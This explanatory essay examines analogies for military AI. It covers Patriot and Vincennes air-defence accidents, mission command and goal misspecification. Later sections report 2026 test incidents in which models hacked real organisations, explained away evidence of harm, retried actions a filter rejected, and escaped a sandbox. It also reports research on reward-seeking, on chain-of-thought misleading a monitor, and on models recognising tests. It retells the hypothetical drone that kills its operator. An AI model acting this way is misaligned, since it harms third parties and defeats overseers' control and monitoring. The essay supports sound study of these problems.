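The Patriot air defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would have accepted great risks. Patriot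 operates at lower altitudes, where it may share the sky with thousands of friendly aircraft.

In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. They sent a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

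The British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), found several contributory causes. Programmers had given the computer very broad criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery lacked some identification codes, and its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

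Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before the computer fired. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley recounts that the officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. A week earlier, an American F-16 pilot had fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to his aircraft, though nobody was hurt.

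The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and almost certainly stopped at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The board thought Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With three million observations, one serious error per million would produce three incidents.

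The board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Hawley had warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if a person sits at the controls.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board. In this case, the data from the ship's computer were correct. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's recordings with what the crew remembered.

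| | What the Aegis system recorded | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A code that civilian aircraft use | A code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude at launch | About 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |

The wrong identity probably came from a control that the operator had to move by hand. He selected the airliner as it took off, but the device that read identification codes stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The device probably picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground.

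The altitude error is harder to explain. The reports reaching the captain, Will Rogers, were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a petty officer began calling out that it was descending. The investigators thought that stress had led him to fit the evidence to the attack he expected ("scenario fulfillment"), or that he had mistaken the falling range for the altitude. Ding describes another possibility. The system had reassigned the airliner's original track number to a US aircraft coming in to land, so anyone who asked about the old number would have heard about a descending aircraft.

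The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it had settled the decision, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and had not answered any warnings. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. None of them found the crew culpable, and Crowe put the main blame on Iran.

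Ding considers "functioned as designed" too narrow a test, because the design made mistakes more likely. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, and no display showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. The Navy spent only a few hours discussing the software's requirements with the designers, and by the time crews tried the system, it was too late to change its basic design. Ding notes that the official report refers to Rogers more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

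The Patriot crew put too much trust in a computer that was wrong, which helped to kill the men in the Tornado. The crew of the Vincennes overlooked correct information from their computer, and trusting it more might have saved the airliner. A general rule about how far to trust AI would therefore fail in one case or the other. Crews need a quick way to check the particular claim they are about to act on, such as an arrow showing that an aircraft is climbing.

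Air defence crews still make such mistakes. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second, though nobody died. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigators blamed a series of missteps, rushed training and failed equipment.

### Written rules and trained models

The comparison with air defence is weaker on repair, because these systems followed rules that people had written. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One-tenth has no exact binary form, so each tenth came out too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours without a restart, the computer had counted 3.6 million tenths, and its error was

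3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place. Specialists already knew about the fault and had written a patch. According to Ding, they gave the patch low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer for so long.

Engineers could correct that arithmetic, and the British investigators could examine the criteria that had matched a Tornado to a missile and call for tighter ones. A trained image classifier has no written criteria to tighten. In the Modern War Institute's *The Autonomy Papers* (2025), Jules Hurst cites a Google classifier that easily recognised vehicles on a road but made startling errors when the vehicles were overturned, even though no programmer had written a rule that vehicles must be upright.

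However, written rules do not make behaviour fully predictable. When Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create tracks of missiles that did not exist. This behaviour was emergent, even though people had written all the rules. If crews and engineers struggled to predict software whose rules they could read, they should probably expect at least as much difficulty with AI models whose rules they cannot read.

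### The human subordinate

In *mission command*, a commander states an aim and the reason for it, and leaves subordinates to choose the method. For example, a captain tells a lieutenant to hold a bridge until noon so that the brigade can cross the river. If the lieutenant finds the bridge destroyed, she knows the brigade still needs to cross, so she looks for a ford.

Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, want to extend this practice to machines. They suggest that a soldier could give a swarm of drones an objective, its purpose, and any limits or preferences. The software could then return an estimate of whether the mission was feasible. They say the soldier and the software would need to share "a common set of contextual reference points", which the Army would build by recording exercises, wargames and decisions as data.

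Comparing AI to a subordinate has practical attractions. An enemy can jam the radio link to a drone, so commanders may have to say in advance what they want it to do. People also cannot steer many machines at once. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes uncrewed aircraft, such as Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, that manufacturers are developing to fly as "wingmen" under a human pilot's direction. The comparison also raises the question of whether a system will act on what its commander meant. This question mostly does not arise in comparisons with equipment and weapons, because something like a warhead cannot misunderstand an order.

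But mission command relies on what armies build up in people over years, starting with shared training. Current language models are trained on so much text that one could probably suggest the ford if given the captain's order. It would still not have taken part in the unit's exercises, and it would not know that this captain says "hold" when he means "delay". Jensen and Kwon call such understanding tacit knowledge and say that it always depends on context. It is therefore hard to record as data, and soldiers often cannot put it into words. Software that flies a drone may not use words at all, in which case somebody must first turn the captain's purpose into a measurable target, at the risk of goal misspecification.

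Loyalty and fear of punishment also restrain human subordinates. A lieutenant who considers killing prisoners to save time knows she could face a court martial and the contempt of her comrades. An army cannot deter a drone on a mission with the threat of prison, although developers can penalise bad behaviour during training to change how a model tends to behave. Punishment also lets an army hold someone responsible afterwards. If a machine misreads an order, the army must decide whether to blame the commander, the operator or the supplier.

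Asking what an order means is the easiest of these safeguards to reproduce. American officers often have subordinates explain their plan before setting out, so that either side can catch a misunderstanding, and a language model can do the same. This does not help once the enemy jams the link, which is when an unexpected situation is most likely to raise a new question. It also requires the system to detect that an order is ambiguous. The Patriot computer displayed the Tornado as a missile without prompting the crew to check whether they were expecting a friendly aircraft.

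Human subordinates are an imperfect standard too. The crew of the Vincennes had shared training, trust and the ability to ask questions, and they still shot down an airliner. Rogers used "command by negation", which lets trusted subordinates proceed unless the commander objects. His air warfare officer, who had served on the ship for five years, passed on the false report of a descent without checking the display in front of him, because he considered the people who gave the report reliable.

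The most useful part of the comparison may be how officers extend trust. They give a new lieutenant small tasks, watch the results, and then allow more freedom. Hawley similarly recommends that trust in automation grow from experience and apply only to particular situations. But commanders would have to start again whenever the supplier changed the model, and a hundred drones running the same model could all misread the same order.

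### Electricity and the combustion engine

Economists call a technology *general-purpose* if many industries can use it, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, whom Wood and colleagues quote, puts AI in this group with electricity, computers and the internal combustion engine, and contrasts it with railroads and airplanes. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued similarly in 2018 that AI is an enabler with many uses and not itself a weapon.

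Many military uses of AI support this view. Wood and colleagues describe its use in logistics, purchasing, aerial refuelling and aircraft maintenance. A maintenance program, for instance, can combine engine temperatures, the stresses of past flights and repair records to predict when a part will fail. Such a program has little in common with a missile, but it could determine how many aircraft are ready to fly.

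The comparison also helps explain why owning AI might not help an army much at first. Many factory owners first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with one large motor and keeping the old shafts and belts. The big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first central power stations, as owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe drew on the history of electricity in *Engines of Power* (2023) to argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces broadly and after a delay, and that they favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology.

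If they are right, the country that builds the best model first may gain less than the one that trains its people and reorganises its forces to use AI. This is a good argument against treating AI as a race to a single finish line, as in the Manhattan Project comparison. It also supports Jensen and Kwon's proposal to teach every soldier the basics of data and AI.

Some military uses of AI have spread faster than electricity did. Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran less than a decade after the project began. It may have spread quickly because targeting staffs could add it to work they already did, and one application does not show that the rest of the force has changed. Still, Maven's speed is a reason to doubt that AI will take 40 years to spread.

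An electric motor works in much the same way in a factory and on a warship, but Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI's commercial success may be a poor guide to how it will perform in combat. AI companies have succeeded in peaceful commerce under the rule of law, whereas war is rare, unpredictable and anarchic. Lessons from civilian use carry over to military maintenance and purchasing, which resemble civilian work, but not to identifying a hidden enemy who is trying to deceive the system.

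Comparing AI to electricity is little help in working out how to control it. Electricity has no goal for its supplier to specify wrongly, and knowing that a device runs on electricity does not help predict whether the device is safe. Governments mostly regulate electricity through standards for wiring and particular appliances. This suggests regulating AI by its uses, but that approach would miss faults in a model that many programs share.

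### Judging each type of system separately

Wood and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the general-purpose view. They want researchers and officials to stop debating "AI" as far as possible and name the system they mean, because a criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. The table gives four of their examples, with a question each raises.

| System | What it does | A question to ask about it |
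|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Matches faces with pictures from the internet | Does it misidentify some groups more often? |
| Primer | Transcribes, translates and summarises intercepted speech | Does it understand local dialects and expressions? |
| Lavender | Ranks people for the Israeli military by how likely they are to pose a threat | Do the people who approve targets judge each case themselves? |
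| Cheongeom | A South Korean anti-tank missile that can lock on to fixed targets without an operator | Do its training images resemble the battlefield? |

Asking about a particular system does not guarantee a good answer. Wood and colleagues point out that the 800,000 images used to train the Cheongeom's software would make less than ten hours of film, and ask whether that is enough. The number of different situations in the images matters more than their running time. Consecutive frames of a film are nearly identical, while 800,000 well-chosen photographs could show a great variety of tanks, weather and terrain.

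General-purpose models also make it harder to distinguish the types. The same AI agent may sort maintenance requests one day and search for enemy units the next, so officials would have to examine both the model and each use of it.

The variety of military AI systems is a better reason to distrust any single analogy than the National Security Commission's claim that AI is unprecedented. Many military uses of AI have precedents, but the precedents differ. The Patriot accidents are relevant to a computer that identifies incoming missiles in seconds, and experience with junior officers may help a pilot who directs uncrewed wingmen. Neither is very relevant to a program that predicts when an engine needs a new part.

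## Does AI pursue what its operators meant?

When a weapon fails, investigators usually look for a broken part or a programming error, such as the arithmetic mistake in the Patriot battery at Dhahran. Some researchers think AI also goes wrong by competently pursuing a goal that its operators did not intend. Sceptics reply that these cases are ordinary malfunctions and that talk of goals makes them sound more sinister than they are. The dispute matters to engineers because they repair a malfunction by making the system work as designed, which may not help if a system with the wrong goal is already working as designed.

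### A target-spotting system with a bad score

Suppose a developer trains a program to find enemy vehicles in drone photographs. During training, the program earns 1 point for each real target it flags and loses 0.2 points for each false alarm. It scores nothing for a candidate it leaves alone. If a candidate has a probability *p* of being real, flagging it changes the score on average by

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 0.2 = 1.2p − 0.2

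This is positive whenever *p* is more than one-sixth, so training favours a program that flags anything more than about 17 per cent likely to be real. If the program examines 1,000 candidates, each 25 per cent likely to be real, it flags them all. About 250 flags are right and 750 are wrong, which earns it 250 − 150 = 100 points. A program that flagged nothing would earn none.

Three out of four flags are wrong, even though nothing is broken. The camera is in focus and the program estimates probabilities accurately. More training pictures might help the program tell the candidates apart, but it would still flag every candidate to which it assigned a probability above one-sixth.

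The mistake is in the penalty for false alarms. If the penalty is *c* points, flagging anything with a probability above c/(1 + c) raises the program's expected score. A commander who wants flags only when the probability is at least 90 per cent therefore needs a penalty of 9 points, 45 times what the developer chose. The developer's penalty may have been sensible for its original purpose. If analysts check every flag, and a missed missile launcher could destroy an airbase, three false alarms for each launcher are acceptable. But if another unit, with fewer analysts, uses the flags as a target list, the program's goal no longer matches what its operators want, even though nobody has changed the program.

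Night-vision goggles and warheads cannot pursue a score at the expense of what their operators meant, because no score shaped their behaviour. A warhead either explodes or fails to explode. A guided missile comes closer, since its guidance system steers to reduce the gap between its path and the target. A heat-seeking missile that chases a decoy flare follows its design rather than the pilot's wishes. But engineers wrote the steering rule, they know that flares exploit it, and the missile can only steer. They can also measure how far missiles land from the aim point, using the circular error probable (CEP), whereas nobody has a comparable measure of how far an AI's score departs from its operators' intention.

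A system can learn the wrong goal even when its training is scored correctly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known examples. In one, researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. In the other, a program meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. A military program could make the same kind of mistake if its training pictures showed enemy tanks mostly in desert and friendly tanks mostly in forest. It might learn to distinguish the terrain rather than the tanks, and it would score very well until the armies moved.

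### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The best-known military story about an AI with the wrong goal describes something that never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about an AI-controlled drone with orders to destroy air defence missile sites. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator had to approve each strike and sometimes refused. In Hamilton's account, the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

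The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary that presented the story as a simulation, and news outlets around the world repeated it. The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he considered the outcome plausible.

The story is therefore no evidence of what any drone has done, but its reasoning about points is sound. If destroying a site earns 10 points and obeying a refusal earns none, the drone misses out on 10 points with each refusal. Penalising an attack on the operator discourages one way of avoiding refusals but leaves others, such as attacking the tower. A designer could instead award 10 points for obeying a refusal, so that the drone gains nothing by preventing one. But if obeying earned 15 points, the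 drone would score highest by proposing targets that the operator was sure to reject. Even at exactly 10, it would score the same for good and bad proposals.

The story also assumes a lot about the drone. Training strengthens behaviour that a system has tried, so the drone would have needed a simulator containing an operator and a tower that it could attack. Otherwise, it would have had to work out how its orders arrived and how to stop them, which was probably beyond drone software in 2023. AI agents built on language models are much better at getting around obstacles, and in 2026 their developers reported real incidents.

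### The 2026 test incidents

AI companies use exercises called *capture-the-flag* challenges to measure how well their models can break into computers. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag", from another machine. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. It found a fourth case in August. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the exercises had left them connected.

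Other companies had similar cases. Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a security flaw at another company, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent AI testing firm that had also run the exercises in Anthropic's July disclosure. Irregular was testing Google's Gemini models when they entered three companies' servers in May, as Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. Gemini reportedly took no information.

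At first, Anthropic saw its cases as closer to operational failures. In its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, Claude regularly described the internet as a simulation, so the company concluded that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. It now identified two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

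The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the situation was simulated. To test whether this explained its behavior, Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points partway through the episode and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

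The researchers also showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5. These copies had the same abilities as the original and lacked only its context, including hours of effort on an unfinished task, but they were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the signs, and something about its situation led it to explain them away.

The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth behaved differently. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped the attack as soon as it realised its mistake. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when researchers restarted it from earlier points. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because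 it shared the fictional target's name. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. None of the instructions had specified which systems the models could attack, so this case resembles a subordinate misreading a vague order.

### A guided missile off course

Biddle likens the incidents to "a disastrous demonstration of a guided missile" that veers off course after people launch it. He objects to observers who treated them as a sign that computers were developing "bad intentions". On this reading, the incidents are alarming engineering failures, and the people who built and launched the technology are responsible.

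Much of the evidence supports him. People designed the exercises, mistakenly connected them to the internet and told the models they had no internet access. They also ran the models without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, as is normal for such tests. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, tried to hide what they had done, or worked with other agents. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated.

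Some news coverage exaggerated the models' independence. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) said the model had accessed the internet "on its own" and placed the case in a series of disclosures about models "going rogue". But Irregular said that Meta's case did not involve a "sandbox escape", meaning that the model had not broken out of a closed test environment. In an OpenAI case, a test agent did break out, and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, saw even that case as a failure of containment more than a new kind of attacker.

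The missile comparison is weaker for what the models did once they were online. A missile that veers off course stops making progress towards its target, and it doesn't look for another route when blocked. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 changed its methods when one failed. In later experiments, Anthropic tested a filter that rejects dangerous actions and found that it would have denied 66 per cent of what Mythos 5 did in the incident. When the filter rejected an action, the model often tried a slightly different version of it. A broken component doesn't behave like this, although the variations were simple and the filter would probably have stopped the model.

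Misconfiguration does not explain every incident. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Biddle is right that none of this requires malice. The target-spotting program has no intentions, and it is still wrong three times in four. Saying that Mythos 5 pursued the wrong goal means only that its training had made it too persistent in finishing tasks and not careful enough about the limits on how it did so. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached real systems, but the wrong goal better explains why Mythos 5 kept attacking them. Anthropic blamed both a "failure of operational security" and models that were not "perfectly aligned",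 according to TechSpot.

Other AI failures look more like plain errors. In the false report about the Chinese ship, which Lillis and Cohen revealed, the chatbot misidentified a cargo. Nothing made public suggests that it was working around an obstacle or exploiting a score. Training might have rewarded it for answering confidently when it should have admitted doubt, but outsiders would need the chatbot's records, and probably details of its training, to tell that apart from an ordinary misreading.

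### How training can produce the wrong goal

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its behaviour and found no single cause. Some training tasks were faulty and had no legitimate solution. In about 0.025 per cent of training episodes, the model responded to such problems with reckless or dishonest acts, such as guessing large numbers of passwords or inventing data, and justified them by saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. This behaviour became less common as training went on, which counts against the idea that training had steadily rewarded it.

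The company suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models push past boundaries more than others, and it has some experimental evidence for this. Its researchers built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, with a task that the model could not complete honestly. None of the eight production models they tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had trained to exploit flawed scoring did so in 38 per cent of runs. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a similar pattern: models learned shortcuts that raised their scores and then applied them to new tasks.

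Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied how this might happen. In much of modern training, an automated *grader* scores the model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which the researchers call *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers created a conflict between the two:

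1. They wrote false documents stating that the grader rewarded one thing and the developers preferred another, and trained a copy of the model on them.
2. They trained a second copy on documents that stated the reverse.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour. The more it followed the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model was.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 per cent of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when they stated that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage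 points during training.

The late version also broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, which suggests it may already have been acting as if finishing was what counted. In 14 coding tests, the model generally became more likely to side with the grader during training, while its preferences between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less.

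These results come from an artificial setting, because the researchers instilled the beliefs themselves and this training run included none of the safety training that companies give models before release. The experiment shows that training for ability can increase reward-seeking, but not how much of it remains in a finished product. If some remains, a military model could perform very well in trials where it expects a grader to reward caution, and take more risks when it expects the grader to care only about results.

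If the scoring process can read the reasoning that a model writes out, training may also teach the model to write whatever scores well, which makes the reasoning a less reliable record of what the model is doing. Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of its Claude Mythos Preview model to the scoring process in around 8 per cent of training episodes, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought). OpenAI's scoring process could also read the reasoning in some training runs. OpenAI offered evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Such a mistake does not always teach a model to conceal things,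 but developers have to check each time.

### From company tests to military use

None of these incidents involved a military system, but Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to have the same weaknesses as other AI. They describe experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, and all tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models and found cases in which a model launched a simulated nuclear strike against its supervisor's explicit commands, which vague instructions can't easily explain. However, peaceful actions were more common than escalation in the first study, and models may behave differently on a real military staff than in a simulation.

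If the problem is malfunction, the remedy is better engineering around the model. Testers should isolate their exercises, check the connections before each run and specify which systems the model may attack. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a run if the model unexpectedly reaches the internet. These measures are quick to adopt and help whatever the cause, so people who favour the wrong-goal explanation should want them too.

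They are less useful when the mission requires access to other people's systems. The US Army wants to use autonomous AI agents to hack its adversaries, according to documents obtained by Biddle (*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, 2026). The Army could not isolate such an agent from outside networks, and a filter that blocked all hacking would defeat the agent's purpose. The Army could block known friendly addresses, but an enemy's network may run through a hospital or a company in a neutral country. Commanders would rely on the agent to recognise when a system was outside its orders and leave it alone, which Mythos 5 failed to do.

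If the wrong-goal explanation is right, the remedy is to change training. Anthropic now makes some training tasks impossible and rewards the model only if it accepts failure and does not try to get around the obstacle. It had early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but it released a version of the model trained without them, partly because employees found that version much more usable and the company feared the tasks made models lazy. It has since called leaving them out a mistake.

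A later comparison shows what the exercises might have achieved. Anthropic's researchers scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. A version of Mythos 5 from midway through training averaged about 5.2. The finished model averaged about 4.1, while a version given more of these exercises from the same midpoint averaged about 2.8. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. But in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, both newer models still took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would act in a real one.

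Højmark and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about fixing the problem through training. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores as well as a model that shares its developers' aims, so training cannot penalise it. More exercises may teach the model to stop at boundaries, or to stop only when it thinks it is being graded.

The two explanations also suggest different ways of using a model's written reasoning. If the model malfunctioned, investigators would read its reasoning as they would a flight recorder. If it has a wrong goal, the reasoning may mislead them, as it misled one of Anthropic's monitors. That monitor, also an AI model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the targets were simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged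 about half. In the research model's case, however, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not written about the harm it had caused. An armed force that monitors agents should therefore check their actions both with and without the reasoning.

For simpler systems, the remedy can take much less work. A unit that received the target-spotting program could ask the developer what it had rewarded and penalised, and work out from the penalty that the program would flag anything with more than a one-in-six chance of being real. If the program also displayed its probabilities, the unit could set its own threshold for each mission without retraining.

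## Can tests before fielding show how AI will behave?

Armed forces decide whether to field a weapon largely on the results of trials. If a guided missile keeps hitting its target on the range, they infer that it will usually do so in war. People who compare AI with precision munitions expect the same reasoning to work for AI. But this reasoning rests on assumptions that usually hold for a missile and are often doubtful for an AI system.

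### What a clean run of trials proves

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and that the result of one trial does not affect the next. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how high *p* could be before a clean run became surprising, meaning that it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives, for small values of *p*,

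p ≈ 3/n

After *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 such trials the limit is 1 per cent, because a system that failed 1 per cent of the time would pass all 300 only about once in 20 attempts (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049).

The true rate may be much lower than this limit, but the trials do not establish that. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the same conclusion from 300 to about 475. Demonstrating a limit of one in a million, the American standard for nuclear weapons in accidents, would take three million trials without a failure.

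The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that soldiers receive the same item the testers tried, and that the item behaves in a trial as it would at any other time.

### New surroundings and new versions

A target-recognition program might pass 300 trials in clear weather and then be used in a region where a tenth of its work is in dust storms. If it fails one time in five in a storm, its overall failure rate is at least 2 per cent, twice the limit that the trials seemed to establish. The trials may also be less independent than they look, since 300 pictures of one truck taken on one afternoon are closer to a single trial than to 300.

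Missiles can fail in unfamiliar conditions too, but engineers know which conditions matter and can test the extremes. A missile that works at minus 40 degrees and at plus 50 will very probably work at 20. Testers cannot make the same inference about a trained program, because it may misidentify a picture that closely resembles two it identifies correctly. The program's ability depends on the data its developers trained it on, and the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) identifies this dependence as a difficulty for traditional testing. Testers who have not seen the data must guess where its gaps are.

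The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, carried out this study for the Air Force. The study's committee said that 75 years of rigorous testing, supported by trained staff, steady funding and dedicated organisations, had helped shape the current force. But according to Federal News Network, the committee found that the Air Force could not yet test AI nearly as rigorously as its other weapons, partly because its test facilities were built for physical weapons.

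Updates undermine the assumption that the item stays the same. A new version of a model is a different item, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials goes back to zero. An armed force that received six versions a year would need 1,800 clean trials a year to keep its limit at 1 per cent. Testers can save effort by repeating old trials on the new version, but this shows only that the new version passes those trials. The force could instead keep the version it tested, but it would then go without the supplier's repairs. Even then, connecting the model to a new database or tool can change what the whole system does.

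### Models that recognise tests

A missile flies the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but some software behaves differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring cars in traffic. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to do this, but language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

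In 96 per cent of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The test was part of the research for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute. Testers therefore cannot assume that the model will treat their scenarios as real.

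However, the figure does not show that the model decided it was in a test, that it acted differently as a result, or that it can tell tests from real work. To know whether it can tell them apart, we would need to know how often it has the same thought on ordinary tasks. Wondering about evaluations would be a fairly reliable sign of a test if the model did so in 5 per cent of real tasks, but would reveal almost nothing if it did so in 90 per cent.

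*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers showed each model 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. They scored each record by the proportion of answers pointing to a test, then calculated how often a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the models ranged from 76 to 89 per cent. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The models were asked directly, however, and the study did not examine whether they raise the question unprompted or act on the answer.

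Evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and its safety-related behaviour changed. But when researchers inserted or deleted remarks about testing in the written reasoning of eight openly available models, the models' answers shifted only slightly. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for publishing little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

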